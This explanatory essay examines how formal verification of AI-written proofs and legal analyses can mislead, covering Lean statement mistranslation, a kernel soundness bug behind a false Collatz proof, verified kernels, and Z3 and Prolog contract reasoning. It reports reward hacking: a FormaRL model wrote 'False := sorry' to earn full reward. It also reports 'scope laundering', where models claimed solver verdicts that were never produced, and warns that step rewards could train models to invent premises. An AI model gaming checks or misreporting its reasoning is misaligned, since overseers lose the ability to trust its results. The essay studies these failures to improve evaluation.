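For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet answered all four. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures, but the tests take work.

### Does the statement match the text?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives an example of how a translation can go wrong, shown here with other letters:

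```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement looks right but is false, because the symbol ℕ includes zero in Lean. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would notice this mistake, since no proof could pass. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the translation covered only the exponent 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would accept the proof and its output would not show that the other cases were missing.

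A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

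Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof exists. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably be wrong too, and there would be no proof. The argument is reasonable for a theorem this intricate, but it doesn't rule out errors that weaken the statement while leaving it true.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, so a reader who saw the Lean file and assumed that it did would be mistaken.

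Overstatement also occurs outside OpenAI. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Does the code compile, and what does it assume?

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 13 million lines of Lean. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until the code had compiled. It eventually compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. Most people may therefore lack the hardware to check a proof even when it is published.

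The result of a check is also specific to the version of Lean used. Two of the 26 files at Artificial Wasteland no longer compiled under the newest release.

The third question concerns axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: `propext` (logically equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (related objects become equal when grouped together) and `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any nonempty collection). If a proof contains `sorry`, its list of axioms also includes `sorryAx`. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation, since it might assume what the proof was supposed to show.

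A longer list of axioms does not always mean that something is wrong. Artificial Wasteland tested a one-line proof about even numbers in two releases of Lean. Version 4.35.0 listed two axioms and version 4.36.0 listed all three, although neither the file nor the meaning of the theorem had changed. The newer version proved a small fact in Lean's library differently, and that proof happened to use `Classical.choice`.

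### Is the checker sound?

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Every number tried so far does. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

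Lean's kernel failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic. Normal Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the faulty expression. But the kernel is supposed to be safe even if every earlier stage fails.

The false proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The proof needed both bugs to pass both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

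Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is close to a counterexample, but the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a proof that someone had relied on.

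The developers' longer-term answer is a checker with its own correctness proof. Lean now ships with four extra kernels, and one command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` as long as set theory is consistent.

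The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November 2026.

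In training, a kernel bug would be a loophole like `sorry`. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Developers could still recheck a sample of rewarded proofs with other kernels, which would take little computation compared with running several kernels on every proof.

### A proved theorem with a disputed translation

Even if all four answers are yes, the English proof may be wrong. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether their solutions always stay smooth.

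Lean has checked two theorems in OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, so they are proved. They answer the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that allows an outside force. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. One theorem covers infinite space, where the solution must also have bounded energy, and the other covers space that repeats periodically.

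OpenAI also published a proof in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the Lean code and found that the two follow different arguments in places. They argue that the Lean check is no evidence for the English proof, though they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the English proof is wrong.

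They illustrate the problem with an example from school algebra. A user gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the user's proof is still wrong.

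One of the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a function F on a two-dimensional periodic surface. Write N⁻¹F for the function with average value zero whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, and ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value of G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions of the estimate are:

- English paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

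Here C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean result is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k and add up their contributions. The English proof bounds each contribution by a multiple of 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so the English estimate also appears to be right. This conclusion comes from reading the English argument, since Lean checked only the weaker version.

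Another estimate, which concerns pressure, differs more between the English and Lean versions. The Lean version contains an additional quantity and is proved differently. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the English version holds only at almost every moment.

Such differences are unsurprising when an AI system revises its Lean code until it compiles. The test is whether the code proves the given theorem, so a proof that repairs or replaces the English argument counts as a success. This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it removes the evidence someone else would need to judge whether the written argument is valid.

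Translating the Lean proof back into English, as Leang and colleagues did with questions, requires further checks. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would have to establish that this second translation is faithful, and then compare its reasoning with the original.

Few responses to the paper have been published. The Spanish science writer Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, describes OpenAI's solution as written in Lean and its translation into human language as a separate task. On that view, the English paper is a commentary, and errors in it would not affect the result. Benjamin Friedman's essay in Proofs and Prompts explains why mathematicians might still want more than Lean's verification. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority, because mathematicians come to know a result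 by studying the argument and trying to find fault with it.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their proof starts from a textbook with an endless list of polynomials, which a computer program can print one by one. The textbook picks one of them, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), and makes three moves:

1. It defines N as the smallest whole number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
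2. It defines r = 1/(N + 1).
3. It claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The claim is trivial if r exists. But if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no N fits the definition and r does not exist either.

Lean can accept a translation even if the original text refers to a number that does not exist. Its library function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and correctly proves that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

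A translator that always answers correctly would have to determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether N exists. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can do this, even with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The oracle could settle each n separately, by determining whether a program that searches for a solution ever finds one. But if every n has a solution, the search for an n without one never ends.

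More complicated definitions make the problem even harder, without limit. The claim about "any computational problem" means precisely that a perfect translator would have to solve problems beyond every level of a standard scale of difficulty, on which the halting problem ranks low.

The theorem applies to a translator that handles every possible text, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A translator can be useful without meeting all three conditions. For example, it can give no answer in some cases, which Bastounis and colleagues say is sometimes necessary. It can also make the hidden assumption explicit by translating the claim as "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This translation doesn't require determining whether N exists, and it shows the reader what remains to be proved.

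The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't establish an error rate for ordinary papers. Similar limits apply to everyday tasks. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, yet provers trained with Lean have solved every problem in PutnamBench.

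The evidence from practice is mixed. Taylor needed about ten hours of classes before he could confidently check that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only the published paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can also correct small errors in papers as they translate them. These corrections help to establish the theorem, but they are the kind of departure from the text that Bastounis and colleagues warn about.

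In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one book it reported that 56% of the target statements were done, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and found none that was accurate. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. People who knew Lean found the failures by reading the code, so they have little to do with the impossibility theorem.

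### Small errors add up

An argument usually needs several translations, and each is another chance to go wrong. If each of ten premises has a 97% chance of a faithful translation, and the errors are independent, all ten are faithful with probability

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So about one argument in four contains at least one mistranslated premise. With twenty premises, the chance that all are faithful falls to 54%. For a 95% chance that all ten are faithful in a ten-premise argument, each translation would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

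Translation errors may not be independent. A model that mistranslates a word once is likely to mistranslate it everywhere, which concentrates the errors in fewer arguments. If the ten translations in an argument always succeeded or failed together, 97% of arguments would be free of errors. In the worst case, where no argument contains more than one error, 70% would be error-free, slightly below the 74% expected if errors were independent.

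A mistranslated premise also does no harm if the proof never uses it, although it could make the premises contradictory.

### Training the translator

Developers can also train a model to translate English problems into Lean better, and the choice of reward is critical. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a translation that passes two tests and 0 otherwise. Lean must compile the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, must judge that the statement means the same as the English problem. Training needed 859 problems and no example translations.

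They then removed one test at a time, trained a model on each version of the reward and evaluated it on ProofNet. Without the language model's judgment, every translation compiled and none was faithful. The model had learned to write statements like this one for a problem in complex analysis:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The name refers to the problem, but the statement is just `False`. This line compiles and earns the full reward on every problem, so translating the problem earns nothing extra. Without the compiler, the model copied English text into its answers. The judge accepted 75% of these answers, but only 0.27% compiled.

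Using both tests together worked much better. On 1,000 problems from undergraduate textbooks, FormaRL raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's translations that passed both tests from 2.4% to 9.6%, with one attempt per problem. Supervised fine-tuning on about 25,000 example translations reached only 7.5%, but more of its translations compiled (20.4%, against 18.6% for FormaRL), so compilation rate alone would have ranked the worse model higher.

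A translation can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of translations that had compiled. People accepted 38.8% of those from the trained model, while the language model used as a judge accepted 50.4%. The judge was also too lenient with an older translator that had not trained on this reward, accepting 37.4% where people accepted 25.0%. Because the gap was about the same, the researchers see no sign that training taught the model to fool the judge.

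The paper's example for the full reward also has serious errors. The problem is to prove that a holomorphic function, one that is differentiable on complex numbers, is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The Lean version of that condition requires only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function. Another premise, as written, requires every set of complex numbers to be open, which is false, so the premises can never all hold and the theorem is trivially true.

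The English problem is faulty too. It allows the open set to consist of two separate pieces, and a function that is 0 on one piece and 1 on the other has a constant imaginary part without being constant. A faithful translation would have kept this mistake, so it could not have been proved.

### Judging a translation without a reference

Researchers are developing tests that evaluate a translation without comparing it with an expert's. Experts are expensive, and a text can have many correct formalizations that look nothing alike.

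Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, divide the task into four smaller ones:

- Grounding: does every symbol stand for something in the text or the library?
- Statement: does each formal statement have the same meaning as its sentence?
- Coverage: does every claim in the text appear in the formal version?
- Inference: does the conclusion follow from the stated premises and steps?

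The Fermat example with zero would fail the second test. Many of OpenAI's incomplete Lean files would fail the third, even if everything in them were accurate. Language models judge all four tests in this system, and the prover helps with inference. When a part fails, the model revises it and the tests run again.

A prover can accept many outputs that are not faithful to the original text. On e-SNLI, a dataset of everyday sentences with explanations, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the outputs from the best existing method in the comparison, but a judge found only 66.3% faithful. The judge was the same model that wrote the translations, so it may have missed some of its own translation errors.

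An additional judge can also make matters worse. If it wrongly rejects a correct translation, the model has to revise something that was already right, and the new version may be wrong and still pass. Xu and colleagues derive limits for this effect when the sequence of candidate translations stays the same:

m · w ≤ new share of wrong results ≤ w + c · f.

Here c and w are the shares of problems for which the system returned a correct or a wrong translation before the new judge was added. The judge rejects a fraction f of the correct translations and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. Suppose the system was right on 60% of problems and wrong on 20%, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct translations and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong results would then be between 6% and 26%, so even a fairly good judge could raise it above the original 20%.

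Repeated attempts make it even more likely that a judge will accept a wrong translation. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the judge model rejected 79.7% of deliberately corrupted translations of ProofNet problems. If a system makes eight attempts and all are wrong, the chance that the judge rejects every one is 0.797⁸, or about 16%. The researchers therefore gave the judge only the first translation that compiled, instead of letting it choose among several.

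Most of these systems translate only statements. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) translates theorems together with their proofs. A translation scores zero if Lean rejects it. Otherwise its score is the average of three judgments by language models: whether it preserves the logic, whether it represents the mathematical objects correctly, and whether the code is clear and concise. On MiniF2F, 49.18% of translations earned full marks, compared with 17.74% on ProofNet. Some of the others may be faithful but badly written, since style counts for a third of the score. The same judges also guided the revisions, which could inflate the scores.

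## Why can every step of a contract analysis pass and the reading still be wrong?

An insurance policy pays a benefit for hospital stays, but not if the injury arose out of service in the police. A police officer's son bites the officer in the ankle, and the officer goes to hospital. A model might analyse the claim like this:

Step 1. The policy does not pay people who serve in the police.
Step 2. The claimant was serving in the police at the time.
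Step 3. So the policy does not pay.

If S stands for "the claimant serves in the police" and P for "the policy pays", step 3 follows from S and S → not P, and a solver will accept it. But the policy does pay. The exclusion applies only to injuries that result from police work, so the correct formula is R → not P, where R means "the injury arose out of police service", and R is false here.

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) put this case to seven language models, ten times each, in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*. Six gave the wrong answer every time. The models answered only yes or no, so nobody knows whether their reasoning resembled the three steps above.

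### What a step check takes as given

The general argument goes like this:

1. A step check establishes that a conclusion follows from the premises that the step cites.
2. Those premises come from someone's reading of the contract and the facts, and the check takes them as given.
3. People in a contract dispute mostly disagree about the reading or the facts, and seldom about what follows from them.
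4. So an analysis can pass every step check and leave most of the dispute open.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how solvers work. Premise 3 is a claim about contract disputes, and it is harder to establish without a count of what such disputes are about. It does fit the work of a court. According to *Pacta sunt servanda* (Crafa, Laneve and Sartor, 2021), a judge has to interpret the contract, find out what happened and determine whether someone broke the contract. Only the last of these tasks resembles deduction.

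Prediction markets, where people bet on events under written rules, also provide some evidence. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hall and Paschal in which a language model scored the clarity of these markets' contracts. The scores predicted later disputes fairly well. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the disputed one had the worse score about three times out of four.

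The table shows four common kinds of disagreement and the premise that a solver would need in each case.

| Disagreement | Example | Premise that someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| What a term means | Someone punches their own face to impress friends. Is the injury accidental? | Such an injury is, or is not, accidental |
| Which clause governs | One clause lets "Representatives" see confidential information, and another defines the word | The definition applies to this clause |
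| What is implied | The recipient may use information only for the purpose of its disclosure | The agreement states that purpose |
| Whether an exception defeats the rule | The recipient may not disclose information, except to employees | This person is an employee |

The claimant argues that an injury nobody intended is an accident, and the insurer argues that a deliberate blow is not. Each conclusion follows from its own premise, so the solver accepts both arguments and the dispute remains unresolved.

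### Open texture

A legal term has open texture if, in some cases, its wording does not settle whether it applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle or roller skates. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

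*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses an ambulance as the doubtful case. One person argues that the rule bans ambulances because it bans vehicles and an ambulance is a vehicle. Another argues that the rule bans only vehicles that people drive for their own convenience, so it doesn't ban an ambulance on call. Both arguments are valid, so to choose between them someone has to decide what "vehicle" means in this rule, perhaps by asking what the rule is for.

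When a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem wrongly includes zero, a mathematician can compare it with the original and see the mistake. The park rule, by contrast, may support two translations equally well. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which defends the formal verification of legal arguments, accepts that a legal argument may have no uniquely correct formalization.

Drafters often choose open terms on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators use words like "reasonable" and "fair" to leave courts some discretion. Translating "within a reasonable time" as "within 30 days" would make the clause easy to check, but would also change what the parties agreed. Other provisions leave less to decide, such as the deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules that *Closing the Loop* mentions, and court decisions can settle doubtful cases over time.

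Dong and colleagues propose a way to measure how open a rule is. They ask a group of readers whether the rule permits a particular case. If x is the share of readers who think it does, the disagreement about that case is

d = 4 · x · (1 − x).

If five of ten readers would let the ambulance into the park, the disagreement score d is 1, the maximum. If nine of ten would, d is 0.36, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Each reader says whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it, and a reader who answers no to both counts as half a vote for each side. The rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

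The result depends on the choice of cases and readers. If every test case is a car, the park rule will look clear. Adding readers or background information may not bring agreement. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research on a similar task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which people still disagreed about many examples after researchers added context and collected more judgments.

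Some judges have asked language models what a term means. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Supporters of this practice hope that a model can approximate how most readers understand a text. In a formal analysis, the model's answer would be another premise that the solver cannot check.

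### Rules that give way to exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless an exception defeats it. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) gives the example of a clause that forbids the recipient of confidential information from disclosing it to anyone "except its employees or partners". A reader who stops before "except" will conclude that the recipient must not tell its employees, although the full clause allows it.

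In the classical logic of Lean and Z3, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after the user adds more, so a translator can't create an exception by adding a separate formula. If the translator writes both "the recipient may not tell anyone" and "the recipient may tell its employees", the two formulas contradict each other as soon as the recipient has an employee, and then every conclusion follows. The translator has to build the exception into the rule: "if a person is neither an employee nor a partner, the recipient may not tell that person".

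This works only if the translator has found all the exceptions. Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and tested whether 17 fixed statements, such as one about sharing information with employees, followed from each. In 12% of the contract-statement pairs they examined, an exception in the same passage reversed a general rule. In another count, 7% of pairs had an exception elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away, and 44% of the contracts contained at least one such case. A solver that receives only the general rule will accept the wrong conclusion in all these cases.

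Definitions cause similar trouble. One clause in an NDA may allow access only to the recipient's "Representatives", while another defines that term to include professional advisers. Together, the clauses show that the recipient may share information with third parties. A step that draws this conclusion but cites only the access clause will fail, although the contract as a whole supports it.

Some logics handle exceptions directly. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a logic with symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission. "Deontic" means that it deals with such duties and permissions. The NDA clause could look like this:

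- r₁: the information is confidential ⇒ disclosure is forbidden
- r₂: the information is confidential, the listener is an employee ⇒ disclosure is permitted
- r₂ > r₁

The last line ranks the rules, so r₂ prevails when both apply. This lets us add new exceptions without rewriting r₁. The ranking is still a premise about the contract, though. The word "except" makes it obvious here, but when two clauses conflict without mentioning each other, the reader has to decide which one prevails.

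*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate contracts, tax rules and other guidelines into a program with defaults and exceptions. A reasoning engine runs the program, and a model uses the results to reach a verdict. The method's largest gain over the strongest alternative was 13.2% on "if … then" statements but only 5.5% on statements with "unless". It also discards any rule that does not compile. If the discarded rule is an exception, the rest of the program supports the opposite answer.

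### Why not check the answer instead?

Checking the final answer would have caught the mistake about the police officer, because the expected answer was that the policy pays. A wrong premise often changes the conclusion, so comparing the conclusion with a lawyer's can reveal the error. An outcome reward can therefore catch some errors that a step reward misses.

The difficulty is that the expected answer to a question about a contract is somebody's reading, whereas a school mathematics problem has one correct answer that anyone can recompute. One of Kant and colleagues' nine questions is about the person who punched their own face to show off for friends and ended up in hospital. The researchers' expected answer is that the policy does not pay, because the injury was neither a sickness nor an accident.

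That is a reasonable reading but not the only one. The person meant to throw the punch but presumably did not mean to go to hospital, and American courts have long disagreed about whether the unintended result of a deliberate act is an accident. The models were also instructed to assume that any condition not mentioned in the question was met, and the requirement that the injury be accidental was not mentioned. Five of the seven models gave the answer marked wrong in all ten attempts, but a lawyer for the claimant might have given the same answer.

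A model trained on such labels would learn the labeller's side of an unsettled question as if it were a fact. Collecting labels from several lawyers would reveal the disagreement, but their vote would not establish which reading a court would adopt. A yes-or-no answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, as the puzzles with correct answers and faulty arguments showed.

### Non-disclosure agreements relabelled by strict logic

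Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how far ordinary reading departs from strict logic. They used examples from Koreeda and Manning's dataset, each pairing a passage from an NDA with a statement about it. The original labels record whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Wang and colleagues replaced these labels with ones based on the solver's test: entailment if the statement follows from the passage, contradiction if its negation follows, and neutral if neither does.

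In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to be checked against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Many readers would say the statement follows. For any given purpose, U means "the recipient may use the information for this purpose", D means "this is the purpose of the disclosure" and A means "the agreement states this purpose". The passage is then U → D and the statement is U → A.

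| Formulas sent to the solver | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| U → D, not (U → A) | sat | The statement does not follow |
| U → D, D → A, not (U → A) | unsat | The statement follows with the added premise |

In the counterexample, U and D are true and A is false. The parties might have agreed by telephone that the recipient would use the information to assess a merger, but not mentioned this in the written agreement. The bridging premise D → A (the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure) would rule this out. Wang and colleagues labelled the example neutral because the passage does not contain that premise.

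The solver gives its second answer whether D → A is true or not. To find out if it is true, someone has to read the rest of the agreement or ask the parties. Many NDAs define the permitted purpose in a separate clause, and if this one did, then even by the strict test the statement would follow from the whole contract. Koreeda and Manning's labels apply to the whole contract, while Wang and colleagues leave reasoning across clauses to future work. Some of the differences between the two sets of labels may therefore come from missing text rather than loose reading.

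The table shows how the labels changed.

| Original label | New label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but the new labels add up to 500: 153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral examples. The total is probably 500, because Wang and colleagues later added examples that were not neutral to reach 610, and 295 of 610 is 48%, the share they report for the most common label. If so, 109 of the 500 labels (22%) changed. The original labels would have included 210 entailments, about a third of which became neutral.

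The added examples are revised versions of originals, many of which lack only a tiny premise. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form" of its disclosure or recording, and the statement is that confidential information may include things people say aloud. Wang and colleagues labelled this neutral because the passage doesn't state that speaking is a form of disclosure. They then changed the statement to "Confidential Information may include recorded information" and labelled that an entailment, though a lawyer would probably accept that both statements follow from the passage.

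Even with written guidelines, two annotators gave the same label in only 81.0% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between entailment and neutral, and a logician settled them. So people trained in formal reasoning could not always tell whether a passage was sufficient by itself.

The guidelines' strict labels also rest on some unstated premises and choices of meaning. Under them, "the company may disclose information" follows from "the company must disclose information". A solver with separate symbols for "may" and "must" would reject this step until someone added the premise that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The guidelines also state that "the company may disclose confidential information" does not follow from a permission to disclose it to affiliates. That is correct if the sentence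 means disclosure to anyone, but if it means disclosure to someone, the permission to disclose to affiliates is enough.

### How five models did

Wang and colleagues compared four methods. In the plain method, the model read the annotation guidelines and chose a label. In the structured method, it followed the instructions for formal reasoning but answered directly. In the other two, it translated the passage and statement into formulas, and then either the model or Z3 determined the label. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

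| Model | Plain | Structured | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 checks the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy. The structured method did worse than the plain one for every model. Reasoning over formulas helped Claude by about 20 points and Qwen and Llama by three or four. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better without it. Z3 beat the plain method only with Claude's formulas. With DeepSeek's and Llama's formulas, it scored below the 48% achieved by answering "neutral" every time.

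Claude's results with Z3 are uncertain. In the paper's breakdown, Claude's errors add up to 12.0% of the examples, but its accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 was Claude's best method, not its second best. Llama's figures for Z3 also conflict, with an accuracy of 42.1% in one table and an error rate of 63.2% in another.

Wang and colleagues defined the labels by the test that Z3 runs, so the labels favour Z3 in principle and penalise a model that reads as a lawyer would. With the plain method, every model's most common error was to label a neutral example as an entailment, which happened in 12% to 30% of all examples. The guidelines had told the models not to rely on outside assumptions, so these errors are failures to follow instructions. They are not necessarily misreadings of the contracts, since a lawyer might accept many of the same inferences.

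Z3 made that error less often, in 1% to 13% of examples, but it missed entailments more often. With DeepSeek's formulas, it mislabelled entailments as neutral in 21.5% of all examples, compared with 9.8% for the plain method. A solver returns "neutral" whenever the translation lacks a needed premise, even if the premise was in the passage and the model failed to translate it.

Wang and colleagues describe three ways in which the models failed.

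A model can report a verdict without running the logic. The models were required to get each label by running the Z3 solver on their formulas, but they often answered "entailment" or "contradiction" when running Z3 on those formulas gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded. A user who sees formulas followed by a verdict might assume that the verdict came from the formulas.

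Sometimes the model overlooked a constraint in the formulas and answered "neutral", even though the formulas settled the question and Z3 answered it correctly. This was rarer, ranging from 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude.

Some of the programs the models wrote did not work. The models confused types of object, misplaced quantifiers such as "for all", or mixed Z3's language with Python. After three chances to repair the code, none of Claude's programs was still invalid, but 23.6% of DeepSeek's and 28.7% of Llama's were. Much of the solver's poor performance with DeepSeek and Llama was therefore due to invalid code and unrelated to legal interpretation.

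The translations could also add rules that were not in the source text. For a passage about returning materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. A valid deduction from such an invented rule would pass the check.

This matters if a developer uses the check to reward each step. A model that draws the natural conclusion about the purpose of disclosure gets no reward, because the step lacks a premise. If the model adds "the agreement states the purpose", the step passes and gets the reward, whether or not the agreement states it. Training would then favour models that add whatever premises their conclusions need. A second model could judge the premises, as in Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT, but its judgments would not be guaranteed as the solver's are.

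Wang and colleagues suggest having a lawyer review the premises. When Z3 returns "neutral", a program would search for the smallest set of additional premises that would change the result. In the example, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this, but it is a good use of the solver because a lawyer can review an explicit list of assumptions more easily than a finished analysis.

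### Insurance rules with and without an expert's help

Kant and colleagues' experiments with the insurance policy show how much the results depend on who supplies the vocabulary. They compared three ways of deciding whether the policy covers a claim. In the direct approach, a model answered yes or no. In the unguided approach, it translated the policy and then the question into Prolog, a programming language in which the computer derives answers from facts and rules. In the guided approach, the model also received an expert's list of the facts that any claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay.

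The table shows the average percentage of the nine questions that each model got right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Direct | Unguided Prolog | Guided Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (guided: o1) | 88 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 60 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 63 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 73 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 56 | not tested |
| Mistral Large | 78 | 50 | not tested |
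| Llama 3.1 405B | 78 | 41 | not tested |

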